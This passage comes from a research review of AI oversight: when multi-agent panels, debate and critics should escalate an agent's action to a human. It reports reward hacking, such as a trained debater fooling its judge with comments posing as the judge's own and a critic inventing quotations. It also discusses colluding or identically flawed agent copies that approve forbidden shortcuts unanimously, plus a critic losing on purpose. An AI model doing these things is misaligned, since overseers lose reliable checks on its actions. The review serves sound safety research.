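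The point about detection matters little for an AI panel, because a developer writes a separate program to count the votes. The circularity is a bigger problem, because how often a panel disagrees depends on the instructions and models the developer chose. Wawer and Chudziak found that their signal became less accurate when they gave every sub-agent the same instructions. A split vote therefore reflects the makeup of the panel as well as the proposed action.

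*Lesions of anterior cingulate cortex disrupt an electrophysiological signature of goal completion in humans* (Oerlemans, Alejandro and colleagues, October 2026) shows that the ACC does matter for a different kind of monitoring. The researchers asked 68 stroke patients to guess which way to turn in a virtual maze and told them each time whether they had succeeded. About 0.3 seconds after feedback, scalp voltage normally differs between good and bad news. This difference peaked at 0.05 microvolts in the six patients with damage to the rear part of the right ACC, compared with 0.81 microvolts in the other 62.

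Six patients is a small group, and too few people had damage on the left side to test its effect properly. The difference was significant in regions the researchers had selected in advance, but not in a search across the whole frontal lobe. Even so, the result is causal evidence about the response to outcome feedback, which both the surprise model and the meta-learning model emphasise, though it doesn't settle which model is right. If good and bad outcomes are about equally common, a signal of surprise alone should be the same for both, so the voltage difference suggests that this part of the ACC also registers whether an outcome is good.

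### Applying the theories to an AI panel

A developer who copied the conflict theory would have the system call a human when incompatible actions both have strong support. One who copied the value-of-control theory would have it compare the expected benefit of a review with its cost, much like the cost threshold for escalation. In that theory control also comes in degrees, so the system could choose between a longer check by the same model, a check by a second model and a review by a person. Copying the surprise model would require the system to record what it expects an action to do and call a human when something else happens.

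These rules can give different answers in the same case.

| Case | Conflict | Value of control | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel splits over rewording a help page | Ask | Act | Act |
| All approve emptying a "practice" database, but a trial run lists live customer records | Act | Ask, if ordinary code has checked what is at stake | Ask |
| All approve sending customer files to an outside server, and the files arrive as planned | Act | Ask, if the estimate includes the cost of a leak | Act |

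In the database case, surprise reveals an error even though every reviewer agrees. The system needs only a written prediction and a way to compare it with the result. This comparison might have stopped the agents in the AI Village from accepting an empty file as a contact list.

Since surprise comes after the action, the system has to make some of the outcome visible before the harm is done. It could run a command in trial mode, apply it to ten records before 40,000, or work on a copy. These steps don't help with the customer files, because a harmful action that has the expected result causes no surprise.

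A further step, based on the meta-learning model, would be to let the system learn from results how much review each kind of action deserves. That could work for frequent mistakes that somebody notices. But if no one discovers a harmful action, the system would count it as a success and learn to review similar actions less.

Computer scientists used conflict as a trigger before anyone proposed the conflict theory of the ACC. Botvinick and colleagues mention Soar, a problem-solving program from the 1980s that reasoned further when it reached an impasse, for example when two of its rules called for incompatible steps. Some recent AI designs borrow from the brain research. In *PsychoAgent*, Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues (2026) describe a language model agent whose controller weighs competing pressures, such as a painful memory and a wish to keep the peace. They call the controller "ACC-inspired"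 but say the likeness is only functional and claim no equivalence with the brain.

PsychoAgent's results have little bearing on escalation, because the agent never had to decide whether to call a person. Its controller is also a single model, with no panel of models that could disagree. In three invented social conflicts, PsychoAgent retrieved 93% of the memories the researchers had marked as important, compared with 50% and 67% for two simpler versions. Human raters did not find its responses significantly better.

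An analogy with the ACC can suggest a trigger, but evidence about brains can't show that it works. Evolution and a lifetime of feedback shaped the brain's monitor. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Anterior cingulate cortex provides the neural substrates for feedback-driven iteration of decision*, observed some of this learning directly in mice, whose ACC neurons carried information about the outcome of one trial into the next. The reviewers on an AI panel, by contrast, often never learn whether an action they approved did harm. Even proof that the ACC responds only to conflict would not show how often three language models disagree about a dangerous command. A developer can measure this only by giving the panel commands already known to be harmful or harmless and counting the disagreements.

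## Whether disagreement survives discussion

How often a panel disagrees also depends on when the developer counts the votes. Many systems use *multi-agent debate*, in which models see one another's answers and revise their own, usually over several rounds, before a majority vote decides the final answer. The models tend to converge as they do this, so a system that checks for disagreement only after the debate may find very little.

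In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) measured how quickly this happens. Seven judge models from seven providers, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku, decided whether 600 short programs were correct. Other models had written the programs, and a full set of tests showed which ones worked. In the first round, each judge voted without seeing the others' verdicts. Before voting in each of the three later rounds, it saw the other six judges' latest verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning from each. Shu could follow 291 of the programs through all four rounds.

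| Round | Unanimous verdicts | Votes changed since the last round | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind vote | 39.5% | – | 91.8% |
| First debate round | 95.2% | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| Second debate round | 98.6% | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| Third debate round | 99.3% | 0.1% | 92.4% |

In the blind vote, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. Debate corrected two of those 16 errors and made the other 14 unanimous. By the last round, the panel was unanimously wrong on 22 programs. A system that escalated every split vote would have caught two thirds of the errors before the debate and none afterwards.

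The dissent that debate erased was only a weak sign of error, though. The blind vote was also split on 160 of the 267 programs that the majority got right. On these programs, escalating every split vote to a human would have caught 67% of the errors at a false alarm rate of 60%, which is hardly better than choosing programs at random. Close votes were more informative. Among all 600 programs, the majority was right on 65.3% of the 98 that split the judges 4–3 and on 85.5% of the rest. Escalating only the 4–3 votes would have caught about 32% of the errors at a false alarm rate of 13%.

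Debate also eliminated the small benefit of an outside check. Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running one fifth of the tests, trying each judge in turn. Changing one vote out of seven can reverse the majority only if the split is 4–3. The replacement changed the verdict in 8 of 2,037 trials before debate, always for the better, and in none after a single round.

### Why the judges converged

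The judges might have converged because they read good arguments. To test this, Shu repeated the first debate round with less information. In one version, the judges saw random verdicts with stock justifications. In another, they saw the real verdicts without the reasons. In a third, they saw nothing from other judges and were only asked to take a careful second look. The table compares the results on the 280 programs with usable votes in every version.

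| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| (Blind vote, for comparison) | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| Only a request for a second look | 83.6% |
| Real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% |
| Real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% |

The second look alone produced about 80% of the increase in unanimity. Real verdicts brought this to about 92%, and the reasons added only the last 4.3 percentage points. Random verdicts led to less unanimity than no verdicts, but they affected which way the judges moved, with 89.5% of the changed votes going towards the random majority on display. Some of those judges would probably have moved that way anyway, since the random verdicts were "correct" 82% of the time and most of the programs worked.

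Much of this convergence is harmless. The majority was usually right, so most dissenters who changed their vote had been wrong. But some dissenters who were right also changed their vote. One judge found a real bug, then dropped its objection and wrote, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

The experiment's main weakness is that it lost 309 of the 600 programs because at least one judge's response contained no readable verdict. The lost programs were the harder ones. The judges had split 4–3 on 31.1% of the 277 programs that dropped out in the first debate round, but on only 3.7% of those that remained. The blind majority had been right on 70.8% of the programs that dropped out and 92.0% of those that remained. The results therefore describe mostly easy cases, and disagreement may last longer on hard ones. One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved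 in 256 of the 277 first-round losses. With that judge excluded, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round, but on only 298 programs.

A smaller test on 141 mathematics problems gave a similar result. Unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2%, and unanimous errors rose from one to seven. The judges in the code experiment were mostly small, cheap models limited to short responses, so today's leading models might keep a correct objection more often.

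### Debate compared with reflection

A second look can have a large effect by itself, so a fair test of debate compares it with models that reconsider alone. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using three copies of each of three small open models. In the *reflection* condition, each copy answered the same questions for the same number of rounds as in debate, but saw only its own earlier answer.

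After three rounds of debate, the majority answer was 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote on the first answers, though the smallest of these gains could be chance. Unanimous errors were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common under debate than under reflection. After twelve rounds on a subset of questions, 94–99% of the groups that had disagreed at first were unanimous under debate, compared with about 36% under reflection. The three debating copies were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, which implies a correlation of at least 0.9 between their errors. The reflecting copies were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10 independent votes.

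Much more disagreement thus survived reflection here than survived the second look in Shu's experiment, where about 70% of the split panels became unanimous without any contact between judges. The tasks may explain the difference, since Shu's judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on mostly easy programs, with no randomness in their answers.

Batra and colleagues also made agents answer immediately after reading the others' answers, before writing any reasoning. Among agents that changed their answer in the debate, 49–65% already gave the new one at this point, compared with 13–35% under reflection. The reasoning these agents then write may therefore justify a choice they have already made, which makes a transcript poor evidence that the change was well founded. However, the other agents' reasoning did have an effect, and in one model it shifted preferences about twice as much as their answers alone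 did.

Debate between models from different developers can also turn disagreements into unanimous errors. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave 4,158 ten-option exam questions to the three models from the error-budget experiment. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions. After three rounds of debate, they agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of these (23.9%). The share was 12% in mathematics and 35% in law. These 469 cases made up 80% of the 586 unanimous errors after debate, and the system could have sent them to a human when the models first disagreed.

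### What debate adds to a vote

Debate often beats a single model, and its supporters argue that a model can notice its own mistake when it reads a better argument. A simple vote also often beats a single model. To separate the effect of discussion from that of voting, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five copies of a model with a vote on the copies' first answers. Averaged over seven benchmarks, a single copy of a small Qwen model scored 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and the vote 76.9%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. On arithmetic, the Qwen vote was right 99% of the time, compared with 76% after two rounds of debate between all five copies.

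Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model of how agents update. Suppose an agent's belief consists of six counts for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 60%. It then sees five answers, its own among them, and adds one count for each. If the other agents are also right 60% of the time, three of the five will be right on average, and the agent's new belief averages

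(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 60%.

An agent's belief in the correct answer may rise or fall in any one debate, but its expected value never changes, which makes it a *martingale*. Voting does better because it combines separate answers. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time.

In the same model, disagreement can vanish without any gain in accuracy. Agents that see the same answers add the same counts, so they become more alike. In the extreme case, all five are right together on 60% of questions and wrong together on the other 40%. Each agent is as accurate as before, but a vote is now no more accurate than a single agent, and errors no longer produce any disagreement.

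This result need not hold for real agents if they recognise good arguments. Choi and colleagues imitated perfect recognition by fixing every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, which raised the Qwen average to about 83%. That method requires knowing the right answers. A version that doesn't, in which agents kept any answer that matched the majority, reached about 76%, roughly level with voting. Plain debate did beat voting in some cases. On medical questions, agents with roles such as doctor and psychologist scored 84.2% with debate and 82.4% with a vote.

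Choosing which answers each agent sees can help much more. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller to choose these answers and to adjust how random each agent's next answer is. Copies of Qwen3-8B debating under the controller averaged 72.3% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 65.3% for plain debate and 65.2% for a vote. The controller also raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average on three mathematics benchmarks from 49.3% under plain debate to 62.6%. A well-designed debate can therefore clearly beat voting, although the controller needs training questions with known answers. Higher accuracy also doesn't make the remaining errors easier to detect.

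Discussion should be most useful when the agents know different things. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, studied tasks in which agents could find the right answer only by pooling clues. They first worked out when a few agents with the right answer can win over a wrong majority. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the majority hides this with probability c. If it does, it comes to adopt the majority's answer as its own with probability a. If it speaks up, agents may reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which this moves them towards the right answer. A small correct minority changes in size each round by the factor

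1 − c·a + (1 − c)·γ.

The right answer spreads only if c, the share of dissent that agents hide, is below γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, that threshold is about 0.55. The growth factor is 1.16 if agents hide 40% of their dissent, so the right answer spreads, but it falls to 0.83 if they hide 70%, and the right answer dies out.

Across nine language models, discussion helped less the further the rate of hidden dissent rose above this threshold. The pattern held on the researchers' own task and two adapted benchmarks but was unclear on a third. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced hidden dissent, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. Switching off step-by-step reasoning made discussion more useful. Models that reasoned first tended to share only the evidence for their own answer, and they more readily changed their private answers to match the majority's. GPT-4o-mini,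 a weaker model, shared more of the decisive clues and gained more from discussion.

### Dissent that the votes don't show

Mansuri and colleagues detected hidden dissent by asking each agent again in a separate query and telling it that nobody would see its answer. A developer could do the same and measure disagreement among the private answers, though an agent that has actually adopted the majority's answer will repeat it in private.

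In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) instead examined models' internal activity, using questions that require an unstated intermediate fact. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, for example, a model has to work out that the country is Spain. The model first answered alone, then answered again after three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Ni and Zou used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is ready to produce to check whether "Spain" was among the top 100.

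Agents switched between 8% and 90% of their answers to the scripted one, depending on the model. In three of the four models, agents that switched still represented the original intermediate fact. It appeared in the top 100 more often than an unrelated fact of the same kind, by 85, 22 and 24 percentage points. In the fourth, a Llama model, the difference was only 3 points, but it rose to 25 when the researchers hid the agent's earlier answer.

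Hiding that answer also changed how often agents gave in. One Qwen model gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't, while the Llama model gave in less often. The significance of a unanimous vote can therefore depend on whether the prompt shows agents their earlier answers. Batra and colleagues found that the same text influenced an agent much more when they labelled it as the agent's own earlier answer.

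An internal trace of "Spain" doesn't prove that the model still believes the answer is Madrid. The model may work out the intermediate fact again from the question while it prepares to give the majority's answer. Ni and Zou tested whether artificially strengthening the trace would bring back the original answer. It often did in one Qwen model and sometimes in another, but not in the Gemma or Llama models. When they let the models debate freely, votes based on internal readings were no more accurate than the stated votes in the first debate round. Such readings might eventually help flag hidden disagreement, but they require access to a model's internals, which most developers who rent models don't have.

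### Looking for errors after a debate

Models that vote alike can still differ in confidence, and Wang and colleagues use this to question unanimous answers. Each model assigns a probability to every option, and the system averages them. It then applies *conformal prediction*, a method that uses questions with known answers to decide which options remain plausible. For n such questions, the system lists the average probability of each right answer from largest to smallest. It rounds 0.95 × (n + 1) up to a whole number and takes the probability at that position in the list as its cutoff. On a new question, it keeps every option whose average probability is at least the cutoff. The system acts if one option remains and sends the shortlist to a human if several do.

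Suppose the averages are 96% for option A, 3% for B and 1% for C. After the last debate round, the cut-off was 26% for mathematics, so only A would remain and the system would act. For law, the cut-off was 0.3%, so all three would remain and a human would decide, even if every model had voted for A.

If new questions resemble the old ones and the developer fixes the number of rounds in advance, the shortlist contains the right answer at least 95% of the time on average. That average covers all shortlists, so when only one answer is left, it may be right less than 95% of the time.

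The method flagged 81.9% of the 586 unanimous errors, along with 31.9% of the correct unanimous answers. Part of this success comes from flagging some subjects far more often than others. In law it flagged nearly everything, including 95.9% of the correct answers, while in mathematics it flagged only 11.4% of the errors. Simply escalating whenever the top option's average probability was below 95% worked about as well, catching 79.4% of unanimous errors with a false alarm rate of 26.8%.

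Escalating every question on which the models initially disagreed would have caught 80% of the same errors, with a higher false alarm rate of about 40%. But this rule needs three model calls per question instead of twelve, and it doesn't require questions with known answers.

If sub-agents still disagree after debating, a system could overturn the majority instead of asking a human. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. After two rounds of debate, the three models were still split 2–1 on 686 of 1,754 questions (39%), perhaps because each had a different role and one was told to resist conformity. The minority was right in 175 of these splits, or about a quarter. The table compares three rules for overturning the majority.

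| Rule | Rightly overturned | Wrongly overturned | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Trained classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

The classifier is a small statistical model that uses 22 features of the debate, such as how much support each side's reasoning got and how often agents changed their minds. It also uses GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments, but most of its advantage remained without them. The gain of 1.7 points is probably somewhat overstated, because He and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each benchmark using the same predictions they scored. The best single cut-off across all benchmarks gave a gain of 1.1 points.

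Reviewers with limited time could use such a classifier to choose which disagreements to look at first, but it can't help with unanimous errors. Even a perfect rule would have raised accuracy only from 74.3% to 84.3%, because on most of the remaining questions no model's final answer was correct.

### Recording the first votes

A developer who wants to escalate on disagreement should therefore have each sub-agent judge alone and record its verdict before it sees the others' verdicts or reconsiders its own. The system can then use these first verdicts to decide whether to call a human. The sub-agents may still debate afterwards, for instance to improve answers that no human will review or to prepare a summary for the reviewer, but the escalation should stand even if they then all agree. Shu likewise recommends running outside checks, such as software tests, before the debate.

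If sub-agents vote strictly separately, each may lack facts that the others have found. In the example of Crane's database, one reviewer compares the command with the request, another checks what the token gives access to, and the third checks whether anyone could undo the deletion. The first might approve the command because it has no information about the backups, which would be deleted too. The reviewers could share the facts they found, without verdicts, and then vote separately. Decisive clues of the kind Mansuri and colleagues describe would then reach every reviewer before there was a majority to follow. Sharing would also spread any false claim to the whole panel, as happened with the empty contact list in the AI Village, so a developer would have to test whether it helps.

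First votes also produce many false alarms. Wang and colleagues' three models initially disagreed on 47% of the questions, far more than most teams could review. The system could let a debate settle the disagreement when the possible harm is small, but a human should see the case when the possible harm is large, even if the sub-agents have since agreed. Neither rule would catch errors that the sub-agents agreed on from the start. Such errors made up a third of the blind panel's errors on Shu's 291 programs.

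## Whether arguing opposite sides helps a judge find the error

Models that discuss a question to reach a joint answer soon agree, whether or not the answer is right. *Adversarial debate* prevents this by having two models argue opposite sides before a judge, who may know much less than either of them. The judge decides who wins, so neither model gains by giving in. The hope is that each will point out errors in the other's case that the judge would not have found alone.

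### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two models get a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human reads the exchange and picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each has an incentive to expose the other's flaws. After training, a model can answer without a debate.

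The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim is true, a lying model will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, and training will favour honest answers. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, debate whether a coding agent should run a deletion command like the one that destroyed Crane's database. Alice says the command deletes only a practice copy. Bob replies that the storage volume named in the command belongs to the live system. Alice cites project notes that label the volume "staging". Bob answers that the notes are out of date and that the current configuration lists the volume under production. The judge can settle the dispute by checking one line of the configuration, without understanding the rest of the system.

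Narrowing also works on questions that would take the judge far too long to answer. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice mistakenly counts 961 as a prime, so she says there are 173 primes below 1,024 when there are 172. She has to give a figure for each half of the range. She says 97 for the numbers below 512, which is right, and 76 for the rest, which is one too many. Bob challenges the second figure, so Alice has to split that half in the same way. After ten halvings, only her claim that 961 is prime remains, and the judge can check that 31 × 31 = 961. A range of a billion numbers would take only about 30 halvings.

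Let H(q, x, y) be the judge's decision on question q after Alice gives answer x and Bob raises objection y. Alice wins this two-step debate if she has an answer x for which the judge decides in her favour whatever objection Bob raises. Longer debates add further replies and objections. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to fast calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Real debaters can miss the best objection, so the proof gives an upper limit on what debate could achieve.

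### Early experiments

To test debate, researchers need a judge who knows less than the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science fiction story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The consultant's answer is wrong half the time.

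| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Persuasiveness therefore seems to help a judge only when an opponent argues the other side.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the test to nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). In six of them, including mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. But on the six tasks without a hidden text, weaker judges did little or no better after a debate than when they answered the question themselves. Much of the gain in the reading experiment may therefore have come from the quotations. Quotations would still help a human review an AI agent's actions,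 because the reviewer has seldom read the files the agent has read.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Newer models do better even without a hidden text, though not always. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic can agree or disagree. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

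| Debater | Weaker judge | Task | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) |

In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more of the right ones. The critics in these pairings were better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked the critics' objections. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critic's opinion. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers examined,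 the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem in 67–82% without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, a developer could measure whether it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and whether the judge checks its objections.

The whole gain came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. For checking a single action, one independent critique may therefore work as well as a full debate, and it uses less compute.

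### Training models to debate

The original proposal was to train models through debate, which researchers have only recently tried with capable models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems without using the correct answers. The model wrote a solution as Alice and criticised it as Bob. A weaker model then judged the solution eight times. Alice's reward was the share of these verdicts that favoured her, and Bob's was one minus that share. In a comparison run, Alice trained without Bob.

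Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she had learned to fool the judge, for instance by adding comments that posed as the judge's own. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions used this trick. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The gain at the peak is small, but with Bob her accuracy stayed near the peak instead of declining. That stability matters because a developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

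Bob learned to fool the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing long critiques, whether or not Alice was right. A limit of up to 150 words largely stopped this, but it also left him less room to explain subtle errors. Against a weaker judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. Whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie therefore depends on the judge and the rules.

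### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test with people. Its 507 participants had no expertise in the topics, which were little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

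Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Debate thus corrected many false beliefs, but the judges were still wrong about 42% of the time on questions with only two options. Combining several judges' verdicts after the debate, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves added nothing.

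AI judges gave mixed results. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while a small Gemma model's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop could be chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that AI judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time on disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change, compared with 70.1% for human judges. A developer who wants a model to judge debates should therefore test that model on the task.

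### Flaws that nobody can locate

Bob could refute the false count of primes because he knew which half contained the mistake. A dishonest debater can avoid being refuted this way by splitting an easy question into parts that are too hard to check. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a debater can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. The example uses a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false but not which one.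 He can only guess, and if he picks a range without a factor, Alice wins. The same problem arose in practice in earlier debate experiments.

In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She breaks this subclaim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates those. His new estimates imply a probability for the subclaim Alice picked. She gains the difference between that probability and his first estimate if she named the right direction, and loses it if she didn't. In the last round, a human's judgement replaces Bob's new estimates. Alice also earns an initial reward if Bob's estimate for the original question supports her answer.

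Suppose Alice's argument needs ten subclaims to be true, exactly one is false, and neither model can tell which. Bob says that the argument as a whole is certainly wrong but that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. These figures are consistent. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gains

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

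She gets no initial reward either, because Bob has rejected her answer. An argument whose flaw nobody can find therefore earns her nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always produce figures good enough to keep Alice's average gain down in this way, using only a limited amount of computation beyond hers. But each extra subclaim per round multiplies the bound on his computation by more than eight, so Alice can use only a few at a time.

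This protection has a drawback for honest debaters. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and Bob gives the same figures. Each figure is off by only 0.1, so Alice gains little by correcting it, even though Bob is completely wrong about her argument. The guarantee for honest debaters therefore depends on *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten subclaims has ρ = 10. If two thirds of a large set of studies support a drug, the claim that most of them do has ρ = 4, because losing a few studies would not change the majority.

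If the argument has d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). With three levels, this is 1/256 for ρ = 4 but only 1/10,000 for ρ = 10. Training can easily miss such a small reward, so the method suits conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence better than long chains of proof. Alice must also know the answer to every subclaim in her honest argument. Without these conditions, the protocol may reject a true argument, but it still doesn't reward false ones on average. The theorem concerns average rewards over many questions and doesn't guarantee the right verdict in any single debate, so it is more useful for training a model than for deciding whether to run one command.

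In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play this game. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the original question. Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. Models that can't break a question into relevant parts probably can't test the theory properly.

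### Debate as a trigger for escalation

Even when debate improves a judge's verdicts, the system still needs a trigger for calling a human. That trigger must vary from case to case, as the judge's doubt after the debate can. Disagreement doesn't vary if a developer assigns two models to opposite sides, because they will disagree about renaming a harmless file as well as about deleting a database. A system that escalated whenever they disagreed would have a catch rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 100%.

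In Carro and colleagues' study of human judges, 61.3% of verdicts after a debate were right. Judges gave 27.6% of the verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, and 75% of those were right. If a system sent all the less confident verdicts to an expert, it would catch about 82% of the errors but also send about 66% of the right verdicts, which is only slightly better than choosing the same number of verdicts at random. In the hidden-text experiment by Khan and colleagues, people's confidence matched their accuracy better after debate than after consultancy, so confidence may be a better guide to accuracy when debaters can quote evidence. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found that people who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

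A system could instead escalate when an objection survives the debate. It would ask the opponent for one specific objection that somebody can check, such as an input that makes a program fail or the configuration entry for a storage volume. Ordinary code would check the objection where possible. The system would block the action if the code confirmed the objection, and a human would decide if neither the code nor the proposer could settle it. This relies less on the judge's self-assessment, but an opponent assigned to object will also raise trivial points that take time to dismiss.

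A critic's objection is more informative when the critic was free to agree. But in the study by Elasky and colleagues, most of the critics' mistakes were endorsements of wrong solutions rather than invented objections to right ones. Escalating to a human only when a critic objects would therefore miss errors that the critic and proposer share, as voting does.

Training a critic to win debates can also destroy this signal. Early in the training run by Kenton and colleagues, the critic, Bob, often conceded that Alice was right. By the end he rarely did, even when his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, because conceding lowered his reward. A developer who wants both benefits could use debate to train the model that proposes actions, and rely on a separate critic that isn't rewarded for winning to decide when to call a human.

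### When both debaters are wrong, or want the same verdict

An assigned opponent has to look for a reason against the action even if the action seems fine, so it may check a fact that a reviewer who only votes would skip once satisfied. But if Alice and Bob both trust the outdated notes about the storage volume, Bob will miss the error and argue about something less important, such as the timing of the deletion, and the judge may reasonably side with Alice. Such shared mistakes are more likely when both debaters are copies of one model, as in most of these experiments. Running Bob on a different model and giving him access to the configuration would probably help more than telling him to argue harder.

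The incentive to expose flaws also depends on each debater wanting to win. If both instead want the command to run, Bob can raise weak objections and lose on purpose. Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version of this with a weakened judge. Their prompts told Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. At first, Bob often overlooked obvious errors or conceded that flawed mathematics was correct. As training continued, the reward for winning overrode Alice's prompt, and she solved the problems about as well as in ordinary debate training, but Bob kept inventing errors. Once training ends, that reward no longer gives either model a reason to expose the other.

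## Whether misaligned agents would disagree with one another

Debaters or voting reviewers that all want an action to go ahead have no reason to expose each other. The statistics on correlated errors don't show how often agents would fail to do so, because they come from models that were trying to give the right answer. An agent might not object to behavior that it also wants, tolerates or has learned from the others.

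Agents could agree on misconduct because they are copies of one model and share a flaw from its training. They could also pick up bad conduct from one another's work, or communicate and pursue a forbidden goal together. Reid and colleagues caution that words such as "plan" and "collude" describe an AI agent's behaviour and its effects, and don't imply humanlike intent.

### The same flaw in every copy

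If training has given a model a settled habit of taking some forbidden shortcut, every copy has the habit, and a panel of copies will approve the shortcut unanimously. A weaker tendency does produce dissent. Suppose each copy takes the shortcut with probability r, independently of the others. When one copy takes it, the chance that at least one of two other copies doesn't is

1 − r².

Let r be the probability that a copy of the model takes a shortcut on a given task, independently of the other copies. When one copy takes the shortcut, the chance that at least one of two others doesn't is 91% if r is 0.3, but only 19% if r is 0.9. Even a low average r can mislead, though, because r may vary between tasks. If the model always took the shortcut on 30% of tasks and never on the rest, r would average 0.3, but the copies would never disagree.

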